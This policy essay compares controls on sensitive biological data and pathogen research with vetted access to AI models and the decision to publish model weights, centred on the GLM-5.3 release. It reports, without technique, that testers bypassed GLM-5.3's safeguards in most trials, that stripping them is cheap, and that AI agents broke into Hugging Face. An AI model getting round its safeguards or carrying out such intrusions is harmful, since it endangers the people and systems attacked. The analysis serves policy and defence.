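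A generative model can memorise parts of its training data and reproduce them later, so a model trained on controlled data could leak people's genomes. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) therefore treats such a model, including its weights, as a derivative of the data. Researchers may train one with NIH approval, but they may share it only with approved collaborators and must delete it when the project closes. The notice describes these rules as a stopgap until the agency issues fuller guidance. Two months later, NIH's *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) asked researchers how to prevent such leaks without stopping useful work.

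### GISAID and the countries that withheld samples

Influenza scientists had to persuade reluctant governments to share anything. For decades, countries had sent virus samples to laboratories working with the World Health Organization (WHO), which passed suitable strains to vaccine makers. Around the start of 2007 Indonesia, then badly hit by the H5N1 strain of bird flu, stopped sending samples. Its government objected that a foreign company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian virus and that Indonesians might not be able to afford it. Scientists in affected countries also worried that richer laboratories would analyse their sequences and publish first, and GenBank offered no protection against either outcome.

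GISAID, a database that opened in 2008, gives free access to users who identify themselves and accept a contract. They must credit the laboratories that collected and sequenced each virus, try to collaborate with them, and not pass the data to anyone who hasn't registered. Contributors keep whatever rights they have in the data. Indonesia agreed in 2008 to share sequences on these terms.

The contract covered credit and control but not vaccines. A separate agreement, the WHO's 2011 Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, requires manufacturers that receive virus samples to commit vaccines or other help in return. Unlike dbGaP, GISAID lets users see ordinary sequence data without a committee first approving their research project, which made it fast enough for an outbreak. During the COVID-19 pandemic it became the main store for coronavirus sequences, with more than 15 million by 2023.

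As with Celera's website, computational biologists complained that they could not republish GISAID's sequences along with their results. In early 2021 hundreds of scientists signed an open letter asking for coronavirus data to go into fully open databases as well. GISAID's defenders replied that many laboratories, especially in poorer countries, would share less without its protections. The openness that critics wanted might have reduced the number of sequences shared, though nobody could measure by how much.

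The more serious disputes were about who ran GISAID and how it treated users. In March 2023 an international team found that Chinese scientists had posted genetic data from a market in Wuhan where many early COVID-19 cases had occurred. GISAID hid the data at the contributors' request, but the team had already downloaded them and later published an analysis. GISAID then accused the team of breaking its terms and suspended members' access for a time. The team denied any breach and pointed to its attempts to collaborate. A month later Martin Enserink and Jon Cohen reported in *Science* that other scientists had lost access without a clear explanation, and raised questions about GISAID's governance.

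An AI company that vets outside researchers could abuse that power. It might approve a critic's application, then withdraw access when the critic finds something embarrassing. A rule should therefore require the company to explain why it cut off a researcher and to allow an appeal to somebody outside the company.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

Controlled access has mostly been used to protect privacy, and a plan to use it for two papers on H5N1 influenza failed in 2012. A February 2026 proposal in *Science* would use controlled access to keep certain data from people who might train AI models to design dangerous viruses. A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), sets out five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) and the controls for each.

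| Level | New data it covers | Who gets access | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below | Anyone | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Users with managed accounts | Activity logs, download limits, alerts for unusual behaviour |
| BDL-2 | How animal viruses with pandemic potential cross between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Users with verified identities | Physical security keys, hidden marks that identify a leaked copy |
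| BDL-3 | How viruses likely to infect people spread, cause illness, evade immunity or resist treatment | Users with approval for a specific purpose | Work inside a secure platform |
| BDL-4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses that spread more easily, cause worse illness or evade immunity better than known natural strains | Users who pass screening in advance | A secure platform with stricter identity checks |

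The vast majority of biological data would stay at BDL-0, and data already public would be unaffected. The strictest controls would mainly cover experiments that link changes in a virus to changes in what it does. Bloomfield and colleagues think these results are especially useful for training dangerous models, because a virus's sequence alone is a poor guide to how it behaves in a body. However, BDL-1 could include routine sequencing of new influenza samples. They would lift controls on any pathogen causing a major outbreak, when quick sharing matters most.

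The case for controlling the data rests on early evidence that models do worse on viruses when developers leave viral data out of training. Access to the data still matters after training, because others can fine-tune a model on what was left out. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA, excluded viruses that infect people. Some of the BDL researchers fine-tuned it on sequences from such viruses, and it became better at predicting other human viruses and which changes help the COVID-19 virus evade immunity. Those sequences were already public, so the proposed controls would not have stopped the experiment. The controls might still deny the next developer the more revealing experimental data, which are expensive to produce. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that their tiers will need revision if models learn enough from ordinary sequences alone.

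The paper also draws lessons from dbGaP, where NIH committees can take months to decide on a request, and some scientists find their decisions arbitrary and practically impossible to appeal. It therefore proposes clear written categories, a guaranteed deadline for each decision and an appeal to a neutral body. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would bind private laboratories as well as those with government grants. Other countries would have to adopt similar rules, because a dataset published in one country is available everywhere.

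### Who pays and who gets credit

*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), an essay by an academic at the University of Virginia, argues that most promotion committees would give a researcher less credit for running a service that screens its users than for publishing a model's weights. Security specialists tend to overlook this objection. The writer sits on promotion committees and says it took years to persuade them to value open-source software as they value papers. The researcher would also have to keep the service running, often after the grant that paid for the model has ended.

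The objection is strongest for small university laboratories, which do much of the work on biological AI. Funders could partly address it by giving managed and open releases equal credit when they judge applications, and by paying for hosting. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that Congress fund a shared secure platform, with user fees covering its later running costs. This would be cheaper than asking every laboratory to build its own, though a platform for training AI models needs far more computing power than one for ordinary statistics.

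A company that sells hosted access has almost the reverse incentives. It already runs the servers, keeps customer accounts and earns money from each user. The main extra cost is vetting people and reviewing suspicious activity, and the company may gain a reputation for care. But because it profits from approving customers, a regulator should occasionally check how it decides.

### Vetted access to AI models

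In 2026 several developers began to offer their most capable models, or versions with fewer restrictions, to approved security specialists. Anthropic set the strictest well-known limits by offering Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, launched in February, is open to many more people. Individuals can verify their identity and companies can apply for whole teams, so that the model's safeguards interfere less with legitimate security work.

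*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* summarises a framework that the Nuclear Threat Initiative published in January. The framework sorts biological AI tools into four levels of risk. Anyone could use a low-risk tool without checks, while users of the riskiest tools would have to document their project and have their institution oversee it. The framework favours hosted access over releasing weights because hosting lets the developer keep control.

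Much of dbGaP's procedure would suit such programmes. Requiring an institution's signature lets the developer hold the institution responsible as well as the user, and yearly renewal removes people who have changed jobs or finished their project. A statement of purpose is useful if the developer can compare it with what the user does. For instance, a security tester could list the systems that the client has authorised for testing, and the developer could investigate if the tester used the model on any others.

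This comparison is much easier to make for hosted models than for downloaded ones. The nearest biological equivalent is the NIH's All of Us programme, which aims to enrol at least a million Americans and requires researchers to analyse the data on its own platform. GAO reports that the programme conducts random audits and that its platform sends an alert when somebody moves a large amount of data or an unauthorised user connects from abroad. An AI developer can likewise log every request and suspend an account within minutes.

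The procedure would have to be much faster than dbGaP's. A defender who waited three months for approval would lose much of the head start over attackers who use open-weight models. Developers could approve known institutions before a model is ready and then add individual users within days.

Checking what leaves the platform is also harder with an AI model. A genetic database can release a statistical result and keep the individual records inside. A hosted model has to release its answer to be useful, and the answer may itself be dangerous. If the model writes a working attack on a piece of software, the user can keep the attack code and reuse it after losing access. Logs may help to identify the person responsible, but they can't undo the attack.

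### When approved users hold the weights

Some research can't be done through a developer's website. Scientists who study how a model works internally need to read its weights, and a hospital may be unable to send patients' records to an outside company. A developer might therefore send copies of the model to a small group of approved institutions. It could then no longer log how those copies are used or suspend anyone's access, and would have only the contract to rely on.

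The risk grows with the number of copies. If n institutions each hold the weights and each has an independent chance p of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If each institution has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that at least one fails is about 10% with ten holders and about 40% with fifty. The true probability is unknown, and institutions with similar weaknesses would not fail independently. But the calculation shows why a group that is trustworthy on average may still be too large.

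A leak of model weights also does more damage than most leaks of genetic data. A leak of one dbGaP dataset harms the participants in that study but leaves other datasets protected. One leaked copy of a model's weights gives everyone the model's full capability, so the controls on all the other copies lose most of their value.

A contract can't undo a leak. UK Biobank could suspend the three institutions' access, but it needed Alibaba and two governments to get the listings removed, and it still can't confirm that hundreds of other institutions have deleted their files. A stolen model would probably spread through sites that cooperate less than Alibaba. A contract is still worth having because it can deter an institution with a reputation to protect. It should copy the NIH's rule on derivatives, so that a fine-tuned version of the model carries the same restrictions as the original.

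For most research, the developer or a public body could host the weights and let approved scientists run their own programs on them there, as All of Us does with genomes. Thinking Machines has proposed a similar arrangement, in which vetted researchers would examine and fine-tune a model on the company's machines. The host would have to check the files that users take out. A small export limit can easily keep users from taking the weights, because the weights are so large, but it may not stop somebody from collecting enough of the model's answers to train a copy. Hospitals that need a model on site could often use a less capable one whose weights are already public. Copies of a dangerous model should go only to institutions that can show why neither hosted access nor a public model would do, and that agree to inspections of the machines that store it.

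## Withholding biological findings that could be misused

Controlled access works only if somebody has built the system before the data arrive. Biology journals have several times had to decide what to do with a dangerous finding when no such system existed, and they have nearly always published it. Scientists seriously tried to withhold part of a finding in two cases, involving bird flu in 2011 and a bacterial toxin in 2013. Both attempts had problems that a rule on AI models could avoid.

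### The editors' statement of 2003

In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax killed several Americans. Officials and some scientists began to ask whether research published in journals might help the next attacker. The US National Academy of Sciences held a workshop on the problem in January 2003, at the urging of the American Society for Microbiology (ASM), which publishes many of the journals concerned. The next day a smaller group of editors, scientists and officials met to agree on what journals should do.

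The result was the Journal Editors and Authors Group's *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003). Its 32 signers included Donald Kennedy, still the editor of *Science*, and the editors of *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They agreed that some information was too useful to terrorists to publish, though they could not capture it "with lists or definitions". If an editor concluded that a paper's likely harm outweighed its benefits, the paper should "be modified, or not be published".

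Each editor would weigh harm against benefit alone, with no agreed method. The signers also promised to publish papers in enough detail for others to reproduce the work, which is a problem when the details needed to do so are the dangerous ones. Hagmann reported in *Scientific publishers consider censoring "dangerous" research* that some people saw the statement as an attempt to pre-empt heavy-handed government regulation. If that was its purpose, it could succeed even if editors refused few papers.

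### How rarely editors refused a paper

The 2003 guidance led journals to withhold almost no findings. Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, collected the available figures. Of 16,000 manuscripts sent to the American Society for Microbiology's journals after they adopted the guidance, three received an extra security review. The Nature Publishing Group flagged 28 of 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008 and rejected none on security grounds.

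The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) screens papers submitted to its journals for findings that could be misused. *Biorisk Management Case Study* (Gordon, Casini and colleagues, 2023) describes how software searches each manuscript for worrying phrases and for pathogens on a government list, while reviewers answer a set of questions about misuse. A flagged paper goes to the journal's editor-in-chief and sometimes to a committee that includes past and present government advisers. By 2023, ASM had never rejected a paper or cut material from one over such concerns, though it had published editorials alongside some flagged papers.

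Other journals screened papers for potential misuse less closely. *One Study, Two Paths* reports a survey in which David Resnik and colleagues wrote to 400 life-science journals. Only about 8% of the 155 that replied had a written policy on dual-use research. One editor had handled dual-use papers without ever having heard the term.

When the US government did step in, it got little of what it wanted. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises on dual-use findings, reviewed six manuscripts between 2005 and 2012, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences*. The first two, in 2005, concerned the 1918 influenza virus. The board approved both but suggested extra wording, which *Science* left out of the paper it published. Kennedy wrote afterwards that officials could advise a journal but could not stop a paper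 without classifying it. Also in 2005, a health official persuaded the *Proceedings* to delay a paper on a possible attack on the milk supply. After meeting officials to hear their concerns, the journal printed the paper as originally accepted.

The National Academy of Sciences acknowledged that the low numbers could mean either that dangerous papers are very rare or that editors don't recognise them. Nobody collects figures across journals on papers that editors changed or refused, and journals have no record of results that scientists quietly drop. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist on the NSABB, told CIDRAP, a news service at the University of Minnesota, that scientists had probably done this "not infrequently" (*Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*).

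An AI regulator could avoid this uncertainty with a simple rule requiring each developer to report every year how many models and papers its staff reviewed for potential misuse, how many they flagged, and what they then delayed or changed. A developer that flagged nothing in three years would at least have to explain how it had conducted its reviews.

### The H5N1 papers

The H5N1 strain of bird flu seldom infects people but has killed more than half of those with a confirmed infection. In the autumn of 2011 two NIH-funded teams submitted papers on altered forms of the virus. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin to *Nature*. Both teams reported that their viruses could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Until then nobody had been sure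 that H5N1 could cause a pandemic.

In December 2011, the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that Nature and Science publish the conclusions of two papers on making H5N1 bird flu transmissible between mammals, but omit the details needed to repeat the experiments. The NIH agreed. The recommendation was not binding, but both journals delayed publication during the debate, and about 40 flu researchers declared a pause in such experiments.

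In February 2012 the WHO called a meeting at which the authors presented further unpublished data. Those present favoured publishing both papers in full once the public had been prepared. The authors revised their manuscripts, and the US health department sent them back to the board, which also received a classified briefing. On 30 March the board reversed its position, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012). It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific corrections.

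NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the board's reasons. The majority now thought that neither paper would help anyone do harm in the near term. They had also heard new evidence, some of it unpublished, that health officials could use the results to judge which bird viruses in the field were becoming more dangerous. And they worried that other countries would see the United States as withholding information that mattered to their safety. This fear was realistic, since Indonesia had stopped sending virus samples abroad only five years earlier over a similar grievance. The majority's fourth point, that both laboratories had worked safely, is a reason not to blame the scientists but has little to do with whether to publish the details.

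The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would directly help somebody misuse the work, and that the systems for watching bird flu were too slow to benefit from it soon. The board's eighteen specialists had the same documents and a secret briefing, but they still split, mostly over factual questions about what the altered virus could do and how quickly officials could act on the results.

In a leaked letter, Michael Osterholm, one of the dissenters, accused US officials of choosing the agenda and speakers to produce a reversal, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012). He added that the board had only postponed the problem until the next manuscript. *Nature* and *Science* published the papers in May and June.

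### Why the details could not go to approved readers only

The board's December plan was for scientists and health officials with a real need to receive the details privately, but the WHO meeting concluded that nobody could set up such a system quickly. It would have needed an office to hold the data, judge applicants from many countries and answer for any leak, and neither the journals nor the WHO had one.

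The law made withholding the findings even harder. A 1985 presidential directive leaves American basic research unrestricted unless the government classifies it, with "nothing in between", as *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* puts it. Classification was hardly practical for work that two teams had already done in ordinary laboratories.

Export law helped block a middle course between full publication and none. It generally doesn't restrict published research, but if an author withholds part of a paper and sends it privately to a colleague abroad, that part is not public and the author may need a licence. Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013), in *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research*, recall that after several months officials told the board that redaction was not feasible. Partly because of export rules, the methods and results had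 to be published in full or not at all. The Dutch government went further and required an export licence for publishing an H5N1 paper.

This weakens the reversal as a precedent for openness. The board said new information had changed its view of the risks, but by then its preferred option was no longer available and it had to choose between full publication and none. All 18 voting members, including those who wanted the papers published, still called for a way to share sensitive findings with approved people. Biosecurity Data Levels, the 2026 proposal for tiered access, would provide one.

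AI developers could be in the same position. Under the abandoned US export rule of January 2025, a company might have needed a licence to send weights to a trusted laboratory in another country but not to publish them to the whole world. A government that wants developers to widen access in stages should therefore first create a licence for approved foreign testers.

### The botulinum toxin waiver

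In October 2013, scientists at the California Department of Public Health announced a new type of botulinum toxin, which they had found while investigating an infant's illness. Botulinum toxins are among the most poisonous substances known, and this one appeared to resist the antitoxins hospitals use against them. The scientists had therefore asked the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* to print their papers without the toxin's genetic sequence.

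The journal normally required authors to deposit sequences in a public database and give the accession number. It waived the rule, CIDRAP reported, and the editors planned to publish the data once someone had developed an antitoxin. Casadevall and colleagues, most of whom edited journals and some of whom had sat on the NSABB, knew of no earlier case in which a life-science journal had withheld part of a paper for security reasons. They praised the decision because readers learned of the danger without getting the information needed to make the toxin.

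They also noted that the journal had left unclear who counted as a responsible scientist, how such a person would get the sequence, and who would preserve it. They knew of no formal export review. Relman, one of them, warned in a separate editorial that the strategy could only buy time, and that it would damage research if authors and editors used it "casually, arbitrarily, or frequently".

It was also unclear who had approved the waiver. The journal's editors wrote that the authors had consulted several federal agencies and received approval to publish without the sequences. A commentary in the journal stated that a government committee had reviewed and approved the manuscripts. Korch (2014), in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, corrected this on behalf of the health department. Officials had talked to one of the authors but had not been shown the manuscripts.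 They had no authority to approve or block the papers, had not recommended withholding the sequence and had attached no conditions. The authors and the journal had made the decision themselves, though readers had thought the government supported it.

Other botulism researchers soon complained that California was sharing neither the sequence nor the bacteria, so nobody could check whether the toxin was as dangerous as reported in the papers. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal laboratory best placed to check, waited about two years for the strain, according to an NPR report on the website of GBH, a Boston broadcaster. CDC scientists then found that the antitoxin already in the national stockpile worked against the toxin.

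In December 2014 scientists at the Food and Drug Administration published the sequence. They had consulted CDC staff and knew of the early results that made it safe to release, but the CDC did not publish those results until the following June.

The editors had decided to keep the sequence secret until an antitoxin was available. One already existed, but the people who could have discovered this were waiting to receive the strain, and the journal had not named anyone to declare the condition met. The secrecy ended when scientists at another agency worked out the sequence again and decided to publish it.

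### Was the caution right anyway?

There is a good case for the California scientists' decision to withhold the sequence. They had tested the toxin against their available antitoxins, and none gave protection. Susan Maslanka, who led the CDC's work, suggested to CIDRAP that the scientists might have used an older military product weaker than the one in the stockpile, though she called this a guess. On the evidence they had, an attacker might have learned from the published sequence how to make a poison that doctors could not treat, and they could never have taken the sequence back. Waiting delayed its release by about fourteen months.

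*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) argues more generally that people who are unsure how dangerous something is should usually lean towards caution, because underestimating a danger tends to be worse than overestimating it. It is also unfair to judge the 2013 authors by a test result that nobody had at the time. The department told its critics that it did not normally find agents of this kind, that there was no immediate threat, and that it had chosen to proceed carefully.

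I accept all of this as a defence of keeping the sequence out of a public database, but it does much less to excuse the wait at the CDC. Lewis and colleagues add that if caution is based on uncertainty, information that would reduce the uncertainty is very valuable, and here the restriction prevented that information from being produced. It also left fewer laboratories able to work on a treatment. They thought the worst plausible outcome was a new weapon for terrorists rather than a global catastrophe, which strengthens the case for sharing the sequence with at least some other laboratories.

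Paul Keim, a former chair of the NSABB, took much the same view in a 2015 commentary. He praised the researchers for raising the alarm and the journal for printing the warning. But he thought the researchers could have sent the strain to other laboratories sooner, perhaps before the papers appeared, and could have shared the sequence under confidential agreements. To keep scientists from using secrecy against their competitors, he proposed having a third party with no stake in the research hold the data, or requiring their release on a fixed date.

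### US policy since 2012

Both disputes reached the government after the experiments were finished. The NSABB complained about this in 2012 and wanted scientists to identify potential for misuse early in a project. US policy has since moved in that direction, though it has changed course several times.

| Date | What the government did |
|---|---|
| March 2012 | Told agencies to review the research they fund on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins |
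| 2014 | Told institutions to review such work too, and paused money for some gain-of-function studies, which give a pathogen new or stronger properties |
| 2017 | Set up review by the health department before it funded work on enhanced pandemic pathogens |
| 2024 | Issued a single policy to cover both kinds of research |
| May 2025 | Ordered a replacement, and a halt to federal money for dangerous gain-of-function work in the meantime |
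| July 2026 | Issued the replacement, which bans that money outright |

Critics have long argued that the earlier reviews caught too little. Reason (2025) notes that the health department's panel examined only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them. The 2024 policy had little chance to do better, because President Trump's Executive Order 14292 of May 2025 called for a replacement. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025) describe the 2024 policy as introduced and "then quickly rescinded".

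The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), took fourteen months. It bars federal agencies from funding research that is likely to make a pathogen more dangerous in any of seven listed ways, if the result could seriously harm society. Before applying for funding, scientists must state in writing whether their project might fall into this category. If it might, they and their institution assess the risks, and a single government-wide review body advises the funder, normally within 90 days. That body may also audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project falls outside the category. Scientists whose work turns out to meet the definition must stop at once and tell the funder within 24 hours. If they fail to report, they and their institution can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

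This puts the main decision where the NSABB wanted it. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the old policies applied to lists of pathogens, whereas the new one covers research based on what it could lead to. The new policy can therefore apply to dangers nobody has listed, but scientists find it harder to tell in advance whether their own work is covered. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks officials could apply the policy too loosely or too harshly, according to the Chinese site Huxiu. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall expects the policy to deter research on infectious disease in general. ASM objected in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks.

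The pause that began in 2025 gives these worries some support. It affected 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept paused projects on hold until the review body existed and agencies had issued detailed guidance. The deadlines for these two steps were in October and November 2026.

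The policy does far less about publication. Journals "should consider" setting up a review procedure, and authors must describe their precautions if a journal asks. This leaves editors in roughly the same position as in 2003. The policy would probably not have covered the botulinum toxin, since the California team found it in a patient's sample and was not trying to make anything more dangerous. Purely computational work, including software that designs new biological agents, is mostly outside the ban, though anyone with federal funding who plans to make such an agent must go through review. Laboratories without federal funding need not comply, and the government's new rule on synthetic DNA has the same gap.

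### Deciding before the model is finished

Review at publication came too late in biology for two reasons, and only the second applies fully to AI. First, the finding had already spread. Fouchier described his results at a conference in September 2011, before the NSABB had seen the manuscript. Second, as Lewis and colleagues point out, bad actors learn from a public dispute over what to censor which results specialists fear most. Model weights are easier to contain than findings, because a developer can demonstrate a model on stage, or sell access to it for months, and still keep the weights private.

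The second reason is that the people involved had too much to lose by then. Scientists build careers on their papers, so the National Academy of Sciences thought the end of a project was a poor time to impose restrictions. A developer that has trained a model has already spent the money and may have promised the weights to customers or investors. It should therefore state before training which test results would stop it from publishing the weights, and who will run the tests. Nobody can predict exactly what a model will be able to do, so the developer also needs to decide again after training, before it announces a release date. The 24-hour rule in the 2026 policy is a useful precedent for how to respond if a test reveals an unexpected ability between those two decisions.

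A developer that withholds weights "until defences are ready" would repeat the journal's mistake, because nobody could tell when that condition had been met. The condition needs a test, such as whether the makers of listed software have repaired the flaws the model found. It also needs a judge other than the developer, who can see the evidence and must decide by a set date. Keim's fixed release date would suit a genetic sequence that stops being dangerous once a treatment exists, but for weights the date should only require the judge to review the evidence again.

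The CDC could not test California's claim without the bacteria, and sharing them carried some risk. A developer has less excuse for delay because it can let a government laboratory test a hosted copy within days, and it can publish a warning about what the model can do while the tests are running. The regulator should set a deadline for that access, particularly when the developer says the model is too dangerous for anyone else to see. How bad the results must be to justify withholding the weights is a separate question that depends on the marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do.

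## Deciding whether a model's weights can be published

In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that could build cyberattacks almost as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from the public since April. People had argued for years about whether anyone should publish such a model. After the release, they argued about what it could actually do and how much harm was resulting.

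### The case for publishing weights

Researchers and businesses like open-weight models because they can run them on their own machines, retrain them and combine them, and usually pay less. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article on the dispute, lists these advantages alongside the risks. Users also gain independence, because a model on their own computer will still be there next year, at the same price and working the same way (Vonk, 2026, *Open weights, no brakes*). Anthropic's customers had no such assurance in June, when the company switched off two hosted models for everyone after a government order.

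Open weights also let outsiders study a model directly, and defenders can use an open model when a hosted one blocks their requests. In July, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. According to *Media Monitor*, Hugging Face analysed the attack with an open model because its questions set off the closed models' security filters.

Published model weights are harder to repair than Linux, the open-source operating system to which some supporters compare open models. A large community finds flaws in Linux, and a programmer can correct a faulty line and send everyone an update. Nobody can reliably locate a dangerous ability in a model's weights and remove it, and even if someone could, people who wanted that ability would keep the old copy.

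Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute told MIT Technology Review that the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power. An essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, presents them as the only thing that lets activists fight authoritarian rule. That is surely too strong, but a government that can pressure an AI company could get an activist's hosted account closed but could not take away a downloaded model. Vonk, who often argues for local models, concedes that GLM-5.3 shows the drawback, which is that nobody can take the model away from a criminal either.

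Most of these benefits don't require the newest model. A hospital or university can do a great deal with weights that are six months old. Delayed release is a weaker answer to the argument about power, because companies with closed models would keep their advantage during those months, and that advantage could be large when AI is improving quickly.

### Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3

Fasano and colleagues published Anthropic's analysis on 29 September. One of its tests, ExploitBench, requires a model to build a complete attack from a known bug in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Vonk reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference too small to show that either is better. A harder test required the models to take control of open-source programs. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview in 6. Z.ai's previous model,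 GLM-5.2, had scored zero.

One of Anthropic's researchers also set GLM-5.3 to work on a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious users could do, but accepted that defenders could benefit too.

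The report blames Z.ai's lax safeguards, but careful safeguards would not have helped much once the weights were public. Vonk estimates that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs about $1,200. The case for restraint would therefore also apply to a more responsible developer.

Anthropic sells hosted access and competes with Z.ai, so it has a commercial reason to find open weights dangerous. Jensen Huang, a prominent advocate of American open models, also has a commercial interest, because he is the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that people run them on. Other groups have tested GLM-5.3. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation rated it the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超*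 (2026). The security firm Irregular reported a more modest result, with GLM-5.3 completing 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but still behind the leading models.

### The replies to Anthropic

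Critics of Anthropic mostly accept that GLM-5.3 is good at hacking but dispute how much this matters. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in early autumn that the model had reached the level of Mythos Preview, that its weights had been public for more than a month, and that little seemed to have changed. He thought a leak of Mythos Preview in April would have led to more attacks, but would have been closer to "an acceleration than a step change in risk". The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said in April that Mythos Preview in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster".

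Lambert had also questioned how many people could use such a model. *claude mythos and misguided open weight fearmongering*, a summary of another of Lambert's posts, reports the argument that downloading a model is not enough to reproduce its real-world performance, because the user also needs enough computing power and the right software around the model.

Then a run of serious software flaws, which some people called "Black October", came to light. It included PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in the language behind much of the web. Lambert (2026) returned to the question on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, still largely standing by the earlier view but "nervous about it". Lambert conceded that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for the expensive change that software companies now had to make.

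October's events don't clearly support either side. The Next Web reported that researchers had found the PHP flaws with OpenAI and Google models, which are closed, so those flaws are little evidence of the danger of open weights. But the lack of reported harm in the weeks after GLM-5.3's release was also weak evidence of safety. Attackers need time to build something, and victims may not notice a break-in for months. Even then, investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used. A hosted service logs its users' requests, but Z.ai gets no such record when a criminal runs GLM-5.3 on rented machines, so harm from open weights will tend to go uncounted.

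There is better reason to expect some benefit for defenders. ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 to trusted partners and launched OpenVuln, a service that uses the model to scan code for weaknesses. A company with engineers can use such a tool to repair its products, but many organisations have nobody to do this. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes firms that spent little on security because they assumed nobody would bother to attack them. AI makes attacking them cheaper, and the paper predicts that AI-assisted defence will give them only limited help. An open model could therefore help browser makers and still leave a small clinic worse off, because the clinic depends on somebody installing the repairs.

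### How a model differs from a sequence

Someone who downloads the sequence of a dangerous virus still needs training and a laboratory to obtain the DNA, grow the virus and keep it stable. A model, by contrast, can supply some of the skill its user lacks. In Anthropic's browser test, GLM-5.3 did most of a day's specialist work by itself.

The model did not supply everything, since the person supervising it was a security researcher who would have known which results were worth pursuing. Lambert describes a similar experiment in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could copy files from a visitor's computer through the Firefox browser. A criminal would still have had to put the site online and get people to visit it. Anyone deciding whether to publish a model's weights needs to know which obstacles the model removes and how hard the remaining ones are.

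Neither sequences nor weights can be withdrawn once published, but the person deciding whether to publish can know more beforehand about a sequence. An author depositing a sequence knows every letter of it, though its meaning may still be uncertain, as with the botulinum toxin that California scientists mistakenly believed no antitoxin could treat. In that case, one clear experiment resolved the uncertainty.

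A developer can't read a model's abilities from its weights, so somebody has to think of each ability, then design and run a test for it. A score on the day of release is closer to a minimum than a maximum, because a poor score may mean only that the testers gave the model bad instructions, and users can later improve the model by training it further or building better software around it.

GenBank can check a new sequence with software and publish it within days. Before a model's weights are published, testers need time to try to make the model do harm, and the developer has to allow for that time before it promises a release date.

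### Marginal risk and its weakness

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed judging open models by their marginal risk. An analyst compares what people could do with the model to what they could already do without it, for example with a search engine, and allows for existing defences.

Almost any capable model can write a convincing scam email, and criminals already have several free models that do it well. A regulator who blocked the release of a new model's weights for this reason would harm honest users without protecting anyone.

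The weakness is that many small steps can add up to a large one. Suppose a regulator allows any release that adds no more than five percentage points to the best open model's score on a hacking test. If the score starts at 30%, ten releases can take it to 80%, and every one of them passes. More generally, if the best open model starts at a score of c and each of n releases adds at most d, the score can reach

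c + nd

although the regulator never approved a step larger than d.

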